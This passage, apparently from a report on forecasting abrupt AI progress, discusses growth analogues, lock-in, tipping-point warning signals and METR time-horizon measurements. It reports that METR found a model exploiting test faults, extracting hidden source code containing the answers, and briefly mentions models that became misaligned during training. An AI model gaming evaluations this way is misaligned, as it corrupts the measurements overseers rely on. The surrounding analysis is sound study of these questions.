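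Growth could accelerate again even if it has risen in steps, and Hanson's steps lead to an even more abrupt acceleration than Roodman's curve. The weak data mainly undermine predictions of when this would happen. A smooth curve could be used to estimate roughly when to expect the next acceleration, but two or three separate revolutions with different causes provide little basis for an estimate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still considers accelerating growth a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the past. Christiano summed up his own forecast from history as "maybe, maybe not", and thought even that was a useful correction for people who assume that the future will resemble the last few decades.

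### Getting stuck with one technology

A slow change can still be hard to undo. The economist Paul David made this point in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), about the layout used on most English-language keyboards. The layout dates from typewriters of the 1870s, whose mechanical problems disappeared long ago. David argued that it survived because typists learned the layout that offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it, so each new user gave the next one more reason to choose it.

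W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models how chance early sales can lock a market into one product. Two products, A and B, compete for two equally common kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order. One kind values A ten units more than B, the other values B ten units more than A, and every earlier buyer of a product makes it worth one unit more. At first, people buy their favourites. But once one product is 11 buyers ahead, even people who prefer the other choose the leader, and its lead grows with every sale.

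In this example, one product wins after 121 buyers on average, and chance decides which. If A is five buyers ahead early on, it already has a 73% chance of winning, although it is no better than B. A thousand buyers after the lead reaches 11, it has grown to 1,011. Anyone who then switched alone would give up far more than the ten units they gain from their favourite. This is hysteresis, because a change as small as the early lead that decided the outcome is far too small to reverse it. Everyone could still switch together if someone could organise it.

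David also claimed that the winning keyboard was a poor one. He cited a wartime US Navy trial in which retraining typists on a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the trial was badly controlled and pointed out that Dvorak, who had served as a Navy efficiency expert, may have been involved in it. A government trial in 1956 found no case for retraining, since typists given extra practice on QWERTY did at least as well as those who switched. Later laboratory work suggested that Dvorak's layout was at most a few per cent faster.

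If the better layout saves so little, keeping the old one may be sensible. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore reserve the serious charge of lock-in for cases where people could have known of a better alternative and would have been better off switching, even after the expense of doing so. QWERTY probably isn't such a case. Their argument doesn't refute Arthur's mechanism, but it shows that a technology's survival alone doesn't prove that its users are trapped. A company that has built all its software around one AI supplier may stay because leaving would ruin it, or because the rival is only slightly better. QWERTY is also a poor guide to whether political regimes or values would persist, because no ruler is defending it.

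### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some possible shifts are missing from the historical record for a different reason. If a past catastrophe had prevented people from existing, nobody would be here to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap the *anthropic shadow* in a 2010 paper of that name. Suppose a certain kind of disaster had a probability P of happening in the past, and that our ancestors would have survived it with probability Q. Then

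chance that survivors find it in their past = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it when it does, only 9% of the worlds with survivors have the disaster in their history. Survivors who took that 9% as the true risk would underestimate it more than fivefold. If no one can survive the disaster, survivors will never find one in their past, however likely it was.

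In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion. He agrees that we can't find such an event in our past, but argues that this creates no bias, because our survival is itself evidence about the risk. Humanity had a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries if the risk was 1% a century, but only a 0.1% chance if it was 50%. Our survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 900 to one. Defenders of the shadow reply that observers must find themselves in a world that survived, whatever the risk was, so their survival isn't evidence about it. More historical data can't settle the dispute, because it is about whether one's own existence counts as evidence.

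The shadow applies only to events that would have left no observers, so it doesn't affect AI Impacts' count of jumps or the history of keyboards. It does weaken the argument that humanity will survive this technological revolution because it survived every earlier one. Even on Thomas's view, past survival is reassuring only about dangers that existed in the past, and advanced AI didn't exist then.

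### Tests for a good analogue

A useful historical analogue shares a mechanism with the case it is compared to. Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, as summarised by Garfinkel, describes such a mechanism in enough detail to check. Trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the new industries then supported more research. A forecaster who uses this as a model for AI should name the corresponding links, rather than just say that AI is "like the Industrial Revolution", so that each link can be measured. For example, AI systems might raise a company's revenue, which then pays for more chips and better AI.

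Researchers should choose cases before anyone knows how they turned out. QWERTY became famous because it lasted, and nuclear weapons because they were so much more powerful than earlier bombs. For AI, researchers could publish a list of tests today, with the trend expected on each, and count the jumps over the next three years. That would avoid the bias in AI Impacts' sample and stop people from choosing the most dramatic graph afterwards. It would not settle the harder question of which wider group of cases AI belongs to.

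Any count of past cases must also include those where the jump, lock-in or predicted growth did not happen. AI Impacts did this unusually well, reporting the 26 trends in which it found no large robust jump alongside the 12 in which it did. Studies of lock-in should likewise include telex, fax machines and videocassettes, which all became more useful as more people adopted them but still lost their markets. Hyperbolic curves have also failed, including one that implied infinite ship size in the late 1860s and a 1960 model that implied infinite world population in November 2026. The important thing about such curves is how far growth gets before they fail. World population has risen from about three billion when the 1960 model appeared to more than eight billion now.

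## Can statistical warning signs reveal an approaching tipping point?

Counting past jumps gives a rough idea of how often they happen, but it can't show whether a particular system is close to one now. To judge that, ecologists and climate scientists study the system's fluctuations. Near some kinds of tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. An *early-warning signal* is a statistical change in the fluctuations that can come before tipping, and researchers can look for one without a detailed model of the system. The method works well in simulations but has a mixed record on real systems, and very few people have tried it on AI.

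The model with two resting states, dx/dt = x − x³ + a, shows where the slowing comes from. After a small push away from a stable resting state, the remaining distance shrinks at a rate λ = 3x² − 1. When the pressure a is zero, the lower state is at x = −1 and λ is 2, so the system undoes half of the push in 0.35 units of time. When a is 0.38, just short of the threshold at which λ reaches zero, λ is 0.19 and the same recovery takes 3.7 units.

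### Variance and autocorrelation

Nobody can push an ocean current and time its recovery, so researchers rely on the random shocks that a system receives anyway. Let x now be the distance from the resting state. Then

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where −λx dt is the pull back towards rest and σ dW is a random shock of strength σ. In a short time dt, the pull reduces the variance of x by 2λ × variance × dt, and the shocks add σ² dt. The variance settles where the two balance:

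variance = σ² / 2λ

Over a longer interval Δt, the pull shrinks any displacement by a factor of e^(−λΔt). New shocks have nothing to do with where the system was before, so the correlation between one measurement and the next is

lag-one autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

As λ falls, both quantities rise. The table sets σ and Δt to 1.

| Recovery rate λ | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
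| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 |

Variance can also rise because the shocks get stronger. Doubling σ while λ stays at 1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 2, the same rise as when λ falls to 0.25, but leaves the autocorrelation at 0.37. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) warns that steadily growing noise can score highly on the usual measure of a warning trend when no threshold is near. Checking the autocorrelation helps, but autocorrelation can also mislead, because it rises if each shock starts to resemble the one before.

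The two signals measure how quickly a system recovers, and a system can recover slowly without being near a threshold. The equation dx/dt = a − λx has only one resting state for any λ above zero, so the system it describes has no other state to tip into. If λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the system's variance and autocorrelation still rise exactly as in the table. Lohmann notes that real signals can also precede mild transitions, or changes that involve no threshold.

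### From the laboratory to the beehive

Critical slowing down occurs in living things, as Annelies Veraart and colleagues showed in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012). They exposed a population of cyanobacteria to increasingly strong light, which makes the population collapse beyond a critical level. As the light approached that level, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances.

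Warning signals can also work very well in simulations. Masuda's method checks whether variance is rising in a straight line or along a curve that heads towards infinity, as expected near a threshold. In 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states, the method warned of the threshold before it was reached every time. It was less good at locating the threshold. When it gave an early warning, at a pressure below 2.4, its estimate was well below the true value of about 3.08. Each run also supplied up to 50 levels of pressure with 100 measurements at each, which is far more data than most real systems provide.

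Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the signals on honeybee colonies. In the mathematical models they examined, a colony dies out once the death rate of its foraging bees passes a critical value, and it recovers more slowly as the death rate nears that value. The signals were statistically clear in simulated records of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but detecting them took longer and more frequent records than people who monitor hives usually have.

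The team then analysed temperatures from real hives. The signals rose, but they did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better guide, but still a modest one. So even where theory predicts critical slowing down, a simpler measurement may be more useful.

### The Atlantic circulation

The most contested warning concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water at depth. Melting ice and heavier rain can weaken it by making the northern ocean less salty, and a weaker current then brings less salt north. Several research teams have reported early-warning signals of a collapse. In *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one analysis of sea temperature and salinity from 1900 to 2020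 that found increases in both variance and autocorrelation. They call this a robust warning that a collapse could be imminent.

Lohmann thinks the evidence is highly uncertain. In several climate models, the strength of the circulation gives no signal before it collapses. Researchers who searched a simulated collapse for rising variability found that it fell in about as many regions and variables as it rose. Observations of the real ocean also show increases and decreases in variability close to each other. With so many records to choose from, some will look like warnings by chance. If each of 20 independent records has a 5% chance of giving a false signal, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

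The way scientists assemble a long record can also create a signal. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, point out that filling gaps, smoothing and merging data from different instruments can alter variance and autocorrelation. They suggest repeating the analysis on several reasonable versions of the data to see whether the signal still appears.

Even a genuine slowdown in recovery wouldn't show what comes next. In some models, the circulation stops in one part of the North Atlantic and continues in another. Lohmann describes a catch-22 in which the signals are attractive because they don't require a detailed model, but researchers need one to tell whether a signal precedes a total collapse or a minor change. Researchers also can't check the method against an earlier collapse caused by human activity, because none has happened. The Atlantic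 signals are therefore weak grounds for forecasting a collapse, though they are a good reason to measure the ocean more closely.

### Tipping without a usable warning

A random shock can tip a system that shows no sign of slowing down, and early-warning signals can't reveal when such a shock will come. In the two-state model with a held at 0.20, λ stays at about 1.3 until a shock tips the system. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a simple Atlantic model in which random changes in fresh water alone have a 15% chance of causing a partial collapse within 100 years.

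Fast change causes a different problem, because the signals depend on the system staying close to its resting state. Lohmann simulated a system whose pressure rose quickly through a threshold, and the signals became clear only after the threshold had passed. They were even weaker when he first removed the underlying trend, as a researcher with only one record would have to. Removing the trend also removes some of the slow fluctuations that make up the signal. A late warning may still be useful if the system takes a long time to leave its old state, as the two-state model does.

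In systems with many interacting parts, researchers may also be watching the wrong part. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that the standard signals may appear only very close to the threshold in such systems, even when the mechanism of tipping is unchanged. This can happen when another part of the system recovers more slowly for unrelated reasons and its steady fluctuations hide the change.

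Short records make these problems worse. Suppose a researcher takes 20 measurements before λ falls from 1 to 0.25 and 20 afterwards. The true autocorrelation rises by 0.41, but the usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of about ±0.5, so the researcher could easily miss the change. With 200 measurements in each period, the margin shrinks to about ±0.16.

### Forecasts with a deadline

A warning that a system will tip at some unspecified time can never be proven wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue that a forecast should cover a fixed period, such as the next 20 years. Researchers can base such a forecast on λ², which falls in a straight line as steadily rising pressure nears a threshold like the one in the two-state model. Suppose λ² was 1.0 ten months ago and is 0.6 now. It is falling by 0.04 a month and will reach zero in 15 months, so the forecast is that the system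 will tip within 18 months but not within 12. But if λ has been overestimated by only about 10%, the current value of λ² is really 0.5. It will then reach zero in ten months, and the 12-month forecast will be wrong.

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues tested such forecasts on a simulated system. The pressure was equally likely to rise past the threshold or stop short of it. The forecasts were good when the threshold was close and the forecast period was short. They quickly got worse as that period lengthened, even though the simulation was close to ideal for the method.

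The forecasts were much worse when the pressure rose to a peak and then fell. Just before the peak, the trend suggested that the system would cross the tipping point, but in some runs the pressure fell soon enough to prevent this. The same thing would happen if people acted on a warning and reduced the pressure, so a warning that prevented a disaster could look like a false alarm afterwards.

Ashwin and colleagues also studied cases where a slow system drives a faster one. If the slow system tips, it can push the fast one over its own threshold before the slow system has finished changing. A useful warning for the fast system may then appear only once the slow one is tipping. For example, if AI progress suddenly accelerated and caused a financial panic, years of earlier market data might contain no sign of the panic.

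### How often a warning would be right

Suppose a signal appears in 80% of the systems that will tip within ten years and in 10% of those that won't. If 2% of systems tip within ten years, 20 out of 1,000 will tip, and 16 of those will show the signal. The signal will also appear in 98 of the other 980.

chance of tipping given the signal = 16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

The signal raises the chance of tipping sevenfold, to 14%, but most alarms are still false. If the false-alarm rate were 30% instead of 10%, the chance would be only 5%. *Below the Surface* (2026), which applies ideas about tipping points to science as a social system, cautions that early-warning signals have high false-alarm rates and often fail on real data. Whether a 14% chance justifies action depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

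Mistaking the 80% for the 14% is the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that researchers can commit this fallacy by testing a signal only on systems that tipped. Such a test can show that the signal usually comes before tipping, but not how often it appears in systems that don't tip.

Variance and autocorrelation both depend on λ, and researchers usually calculate them from the same record. Once one has risen, a rise in the other therefore adds much less evidence than an independent signal would. If the two were independent, each with the same error rates, a rise in both would put the chance of tipping at 57%.

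The starting figure of 2% matters just as much. If it were 20%, one signal would raise the chance to 67%. Climate scientists can estimate the starting figure from simulations and records of ancient climates. The nearest equivalent for AI is AI Impacts' count of jumps in past technologies, which gives a rate of about 1% per trend per decade. However, a jump in a trend isn't necessarily a tipping point.

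### Attempts on AI models in training

The few attempts to find such warnings in AI mostly concern the training of a single model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why such warnings would be useful. If an ability can appear after a little more training, testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one. A model's internal workings may also change at a different time from its behaviour, so measuring them could give earlier warning.

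*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) looked for a warning of *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to solve new examples long after it has learned its training examples. In one set of experiments, networks learned to translate short commands into sequences of actions. Twelve of 13 training runs ended in grokking, and a warning came first in 11 of those 12. The signal was a measure of how the network's error changes as its internal settings change, not variance or autocorrelation. It appeared after less than 3% of the training time in the slowest runs and after about half in the fastest.

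These results are promising, but only one of the 13 runs failed to grok, which is too few to estimate how often the signal would appear without a jump. Not knowing that rate leads to the prosecutor's fallacy.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes two other attempts. Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied models whose behaviour changed abruptly during further training, including some that became misaligned, meaning they began to act against their developers' intentions. The size of the corrections made at each training step peaked well before the behaviour changed. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived a signal based on critical slowing down for continuous transitions rather than sudden jumps. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) also reported critical slowing down in a language model after about 100 training steps,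 but to describe training, not to predict what would happen next.

A training run suits these methods because researchers can repeat it, measure it at every step and compare runs that jump with runs that don't, none of which they can do with the AI industry or society.

### Would the signals work for AI progress?

Published attempts to apply these signals to real records of AI progress, or to a society that uses AI, are hard to find. Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions that methods based on critical slowing down require, and neither case clearly meets them.

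| Condition | AI development | A society that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable state gradually loses its stability | Capability keeps rising, so it has no resting state, though the pace of progress might | Plausible for employment or public trust, but unproven |
| Shocks are small and simple | New training methods and larger models can cause big, irregular jumps | Recessions, elections and wars cause shocks too |
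| Researchers have enough good data | Each company releases only a few major models a year, and the tests change | Some records are monthly or daily, but few track dependence on AI |
| Pressure changes slowly and steadily | Computing power and automation are growing fast | AI use may spread faster than institutions adapt |

The feedback loop in AI research does suggest one possible measurement. In the loop-gain formula, each round of the loop multiplies a change by g. If lucky breakthroughs and setbacks also affect progress, then

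next round's progress above trend = g × this round's progress above trend + a random shock

The lag-one autocorrelation of this series is g. If g were 0.2, the effect of a lucky breakthrough would almost vanish after two rounds, but if g were 0.9, about half of it would remain after six. As g approached 1, where the loop begins to sustain itself, good and bad periods would last longer.

A company would struggle to measure g this way. If it had data from 20 rounds and estimated g at 0.8, the plausible range would be roughly 0.5 to 1.1, which includes both a weak loop and a self-sustaining one. A round might also take months, so g could change long before the company had data from 20. Good periods can also cluster for other reasons, such as a new training method that keeps producing gains. Measuring directly how much AI speeds up research, as METR tried to do at Anthropic, is probably more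 informative.

### Would they work for societies that use AI?

Critical slowing down is better suited to claims that AI will gradually make society fragile. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that harms from AI could slowly erode society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. If this is right, societies should recover more and more slowly from small shocks before the collapse, and researchers could look for this slowdown.

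Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, came closest to such a test, but with a simulated society. They put 25 AI agents in a community with three factories, where each agent had to consume resources every day to survive. When the researchers removed benevolence from the agents' values, the population quickly collapsed. When they removed it from only some agents, the effect was abrupt at about 25% of the population. They also used an indicator of resilience to estimate how far the community was from a tipping point. But they chose the agents' values and could run the simulation repeatedly, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could spot a similar threshold in a real society from one short record.

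Work on how societies adopt technology is closer to real conditions. The *Global Tipping Points* report (2023) considers whether early-warning signals could help predict beneficial social changes, using the switch to electric vehicles as its case study. For AI, researchers could start with service outages, which act as small, repeated shocks, and record how long a hospital or government office takes to return to its normal pace of work after each one. If recovery took longer every year, that would be evidence of growing dependence on AI, but not by itself of an approaching tipping point, because a system with only one resting state can slow down too.

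## How far can a trend or a model be trusted in a situation without precedent?

If statistical warning signs can't show how close AI is to a tipping point, forecasters have to extend a trend, compare AI with past cases, or reason from a model of how AI improves. All three methods can fail when the future is unlike the past. Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

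### What the time horizon measures

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on tasks that took from a second to many hours, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

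chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 4-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

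Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on which models and tasks an analyst includes. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and projects it one year ahead, using 16 × 2^(365 / doubling time in days).

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025, on 170 tasks | 54 hours |
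| About 4 months | Models since 2023, on 228 tasks (131 days before rounding) | 128 hours |
| 89 days | Only models since 2024, on the same 228 tasks | 275 hours |

In 40-hour work weeks, the slowest trend leads to tasks of less than a week and a half, and the fastest to tasks of almost seven weeks. The fastest trend is based on the fewest models, so one unusual release affects it more. It also changed when METR changed its task set. On the older set, models since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days, which would give tasks of 163 hours instead of 275.

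Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the top by early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in between may therefore reflect a range where longer tasks are barely harder. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Without such units, the shape of a curve can't show whether capability itself is accelerating.

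### Tests too short for the best models

METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that it rated at eight hours or more. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, few remain to show where it begins to fail, so its estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

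In an analysis by METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which fell to nine when the analyst changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. A better record produced a shorter horizon because the failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept the predicted success rate high on long tasks. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced the horizon to about seven hours.

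Cheating caused an even larger problem in June. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
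| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At one doubling every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 18 months. METR considered none of the three values robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 160 hours in a year.

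The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion because choosing what to test is part of research. Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration it had found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

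### Does the trend hold for real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that these measurements greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He points to records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
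|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With β at 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete 93% of three-hour tasks, twice what OpenAI found. Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, and METR's horizons are based on people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume staff who know the code, its three-hour tasks could take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and the predicted success rate would be between 43% and 73%. The contractor comparison used only a small set of tasks, so this explanation is possible, but the adjustment can't be applied with confidence.

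Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures are compatible with fast growth in the 50% horizon and slow growth in the 80% horizon. If the two groups of tasks are assumed to take three and six hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon that rose from 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17, because success became less sensitive to task length. The 80% values are rough because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. But a company that needs reliable results could see little change while the better-known 50% horizon grows quickly.

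### Three curves through the same points

Even people who agreed completely about past horizons could disagree about which curve to fit to them. If a horizon grew from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, the doubling time may have been constant, or each doubling may have taken 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Month | Each doubling 10% slower | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
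|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 28 | 75 hours | 128 hours | 430 hours |
| 40 | 270 hours | 1,024 hours | 410,000 hours |

During the first 16 months, the outer curves stay within about 15% of the middle one. METR's confidence interval for a single model often extends a factor of two in both directions, so its data would be too imprecise to distinguish these curves. Two years later, the predictions range from seven weeks to about 200 years of work. The fastest curve reaches infinity between months 46 and 47.

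Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fitted well with only two parameters, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted badly. With data from only 12 models, a more flexible curve could easily have fitted noise in the data. This is a good reason to summarize past progress with an exponential, but it gives only weak support for expecting the trend to continue. They noted that, among other things, a shortage of computing power could slow the growth and AI that does research could speed it up. They also pointed out that an AI able to do any task an expert can, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds one, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

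Some faster-than-exponential forecasts have already failed. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, and Opus 4.6 reached only a little over an hour in February 2026. These results count against that line, but a curve that bends upward later could still fit.

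Errors in measured time horizons shift forecasts less than errors in the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months. Growing from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 10 months if horizons double every 89 days and 23 months if they double every 207 days.

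### Past cases or mechanisms?

Instead of choosing a curve, a forecaster can ask what usually happened in similar cases. These cases are called a *reference class*. In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about superintelligent AI, debated this method on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this very unlikely, although his own growth modes implied that the world economy might one day double within weeks, with the gains spread across many competing groups.

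The best argument for Hanson's approach is that detailed stories about the future tend to leave out obstacles. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average, and took about 56. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had asked how long other students took. Hanson argued that economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many past cases, but nobody had tested the idea of recursive self-improvement that way. In those cases, progress usually came from many small advances that rivals could copy or buy, so it was hard for one group to stay far ahead.

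Yudkowsky replied that a base rate is useful only when the same kind of process produces the old cases and the new one. Student theses, for example, are much alike. But the human brains that did the research throughout economic history hardly changed, whereas an AI that improves itself changes what does the research. Someone who knew only the pace of biological evolution would have found no precedent for human civilisation, which came from brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky claimed only that reasoning about causes could sometimes show the direction of a change, not its date.

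Forecasters can reach very different conclusions whether they rely on past cases or reason from causes. Grouping AI with the technologies that AI Impacts studied gives a large jump about a 1% chance per decade, while grouping it with Hanson's growth modes gives a precedent for much faster growth, since both earlier modes gave way to a much faster one. Reasoning from causes doesn't narrow the possibilities any further when the key quantity is unknown. Yudkowsky's mechanism leads to lasting acceleration if r, the returns to research, is high enough, but estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

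Events since 2008 have provided some evidence for both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and within three days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple, general method could improve very quickly. Hanson answered that one board game revealed little about AI in general. Large language models also learn many skills through one general method, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But several companies have built them at enormous expense and remained fairly close to one another in capability, which fits Hanson's view better. None of these cases tests what happens when AI does nearly all the research.

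A forecaster can combine the two approaches by treating the base rate as a starting point and the mechanism as evidence. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and the evidence for a self-sustaining feedback loop is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The chance of an explosion then rises to 17%. If the evidence is 20 times as likely, the chance rises to 51%. Hanson would choose a small multiplier for an untested theory and Yudkowsky a large one. Measurements of the loop, such as better estimates of r, would make their disagreement more specific.

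### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability from any of these methods assumes that the method itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include the chance that it isn't:

overall risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance its argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand.

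overall risk = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the original calculation would therefore achieve very little, because the overall risk would still be about ten in a million even if the report's own figure fell to one in a billion.

The problem is worst for extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist discussing black-hole disasters at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Most such errors would not overturn a paper's conclusion,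 but they suggest that an estimated flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably too low.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws in an argument into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For a forecast of an intelligence explosion, the theory might be that better AI speeds up AI research, and the model an equation with a fixed value of r. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model a 60% chance given the theory, and the calculation a 98% chance of being correct. The argument then has a 53% chance of being sound. Work on AI has had failures in both models and calculations. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how well labour replaces computing power reversed when they changed one assumption in their model. METR found a mistake in its own curve-fitting in March 2026, and correcting it lowered its estimates of recent AI models' time horizons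 by up to 20%.

The same correction can lower a high estimate. Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance of an explosion within ten years. If the argument fails, the forecaster has to rely on other evidence, such as a base rate of 5%.

overall chance = (0.90 × 0.53) + (0.05 × 0.47) ≈ 0.50

Roodman's model of world output made it almost certain that growth would eventually explode. If there is a 20% chance that his equation stops holding, and an explosion is then as likely as not, the chance of an explosion is 90%. With more doubt about whether the equation will hold, the estimate falls to 50%, although nobody has found a particular flaw in the model.

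For estimates in the middle, the correction can go either way. This matters for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10% but has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flaw is 2%, the overall estimate falls to 8.4%. If it is 30%, the estimate rises to 14%. A critic who says a forecast is too high because its argument might be flawed therefore also has to say what the risk would be if the argument failed.

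A second argument helps most when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Many AI forecasts are less independent because they extend the same METR data. If the tasks in that data don't represent real research well, all the forecasts that rely on them could be wrong.

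## Could a change caused by AI become permanent?

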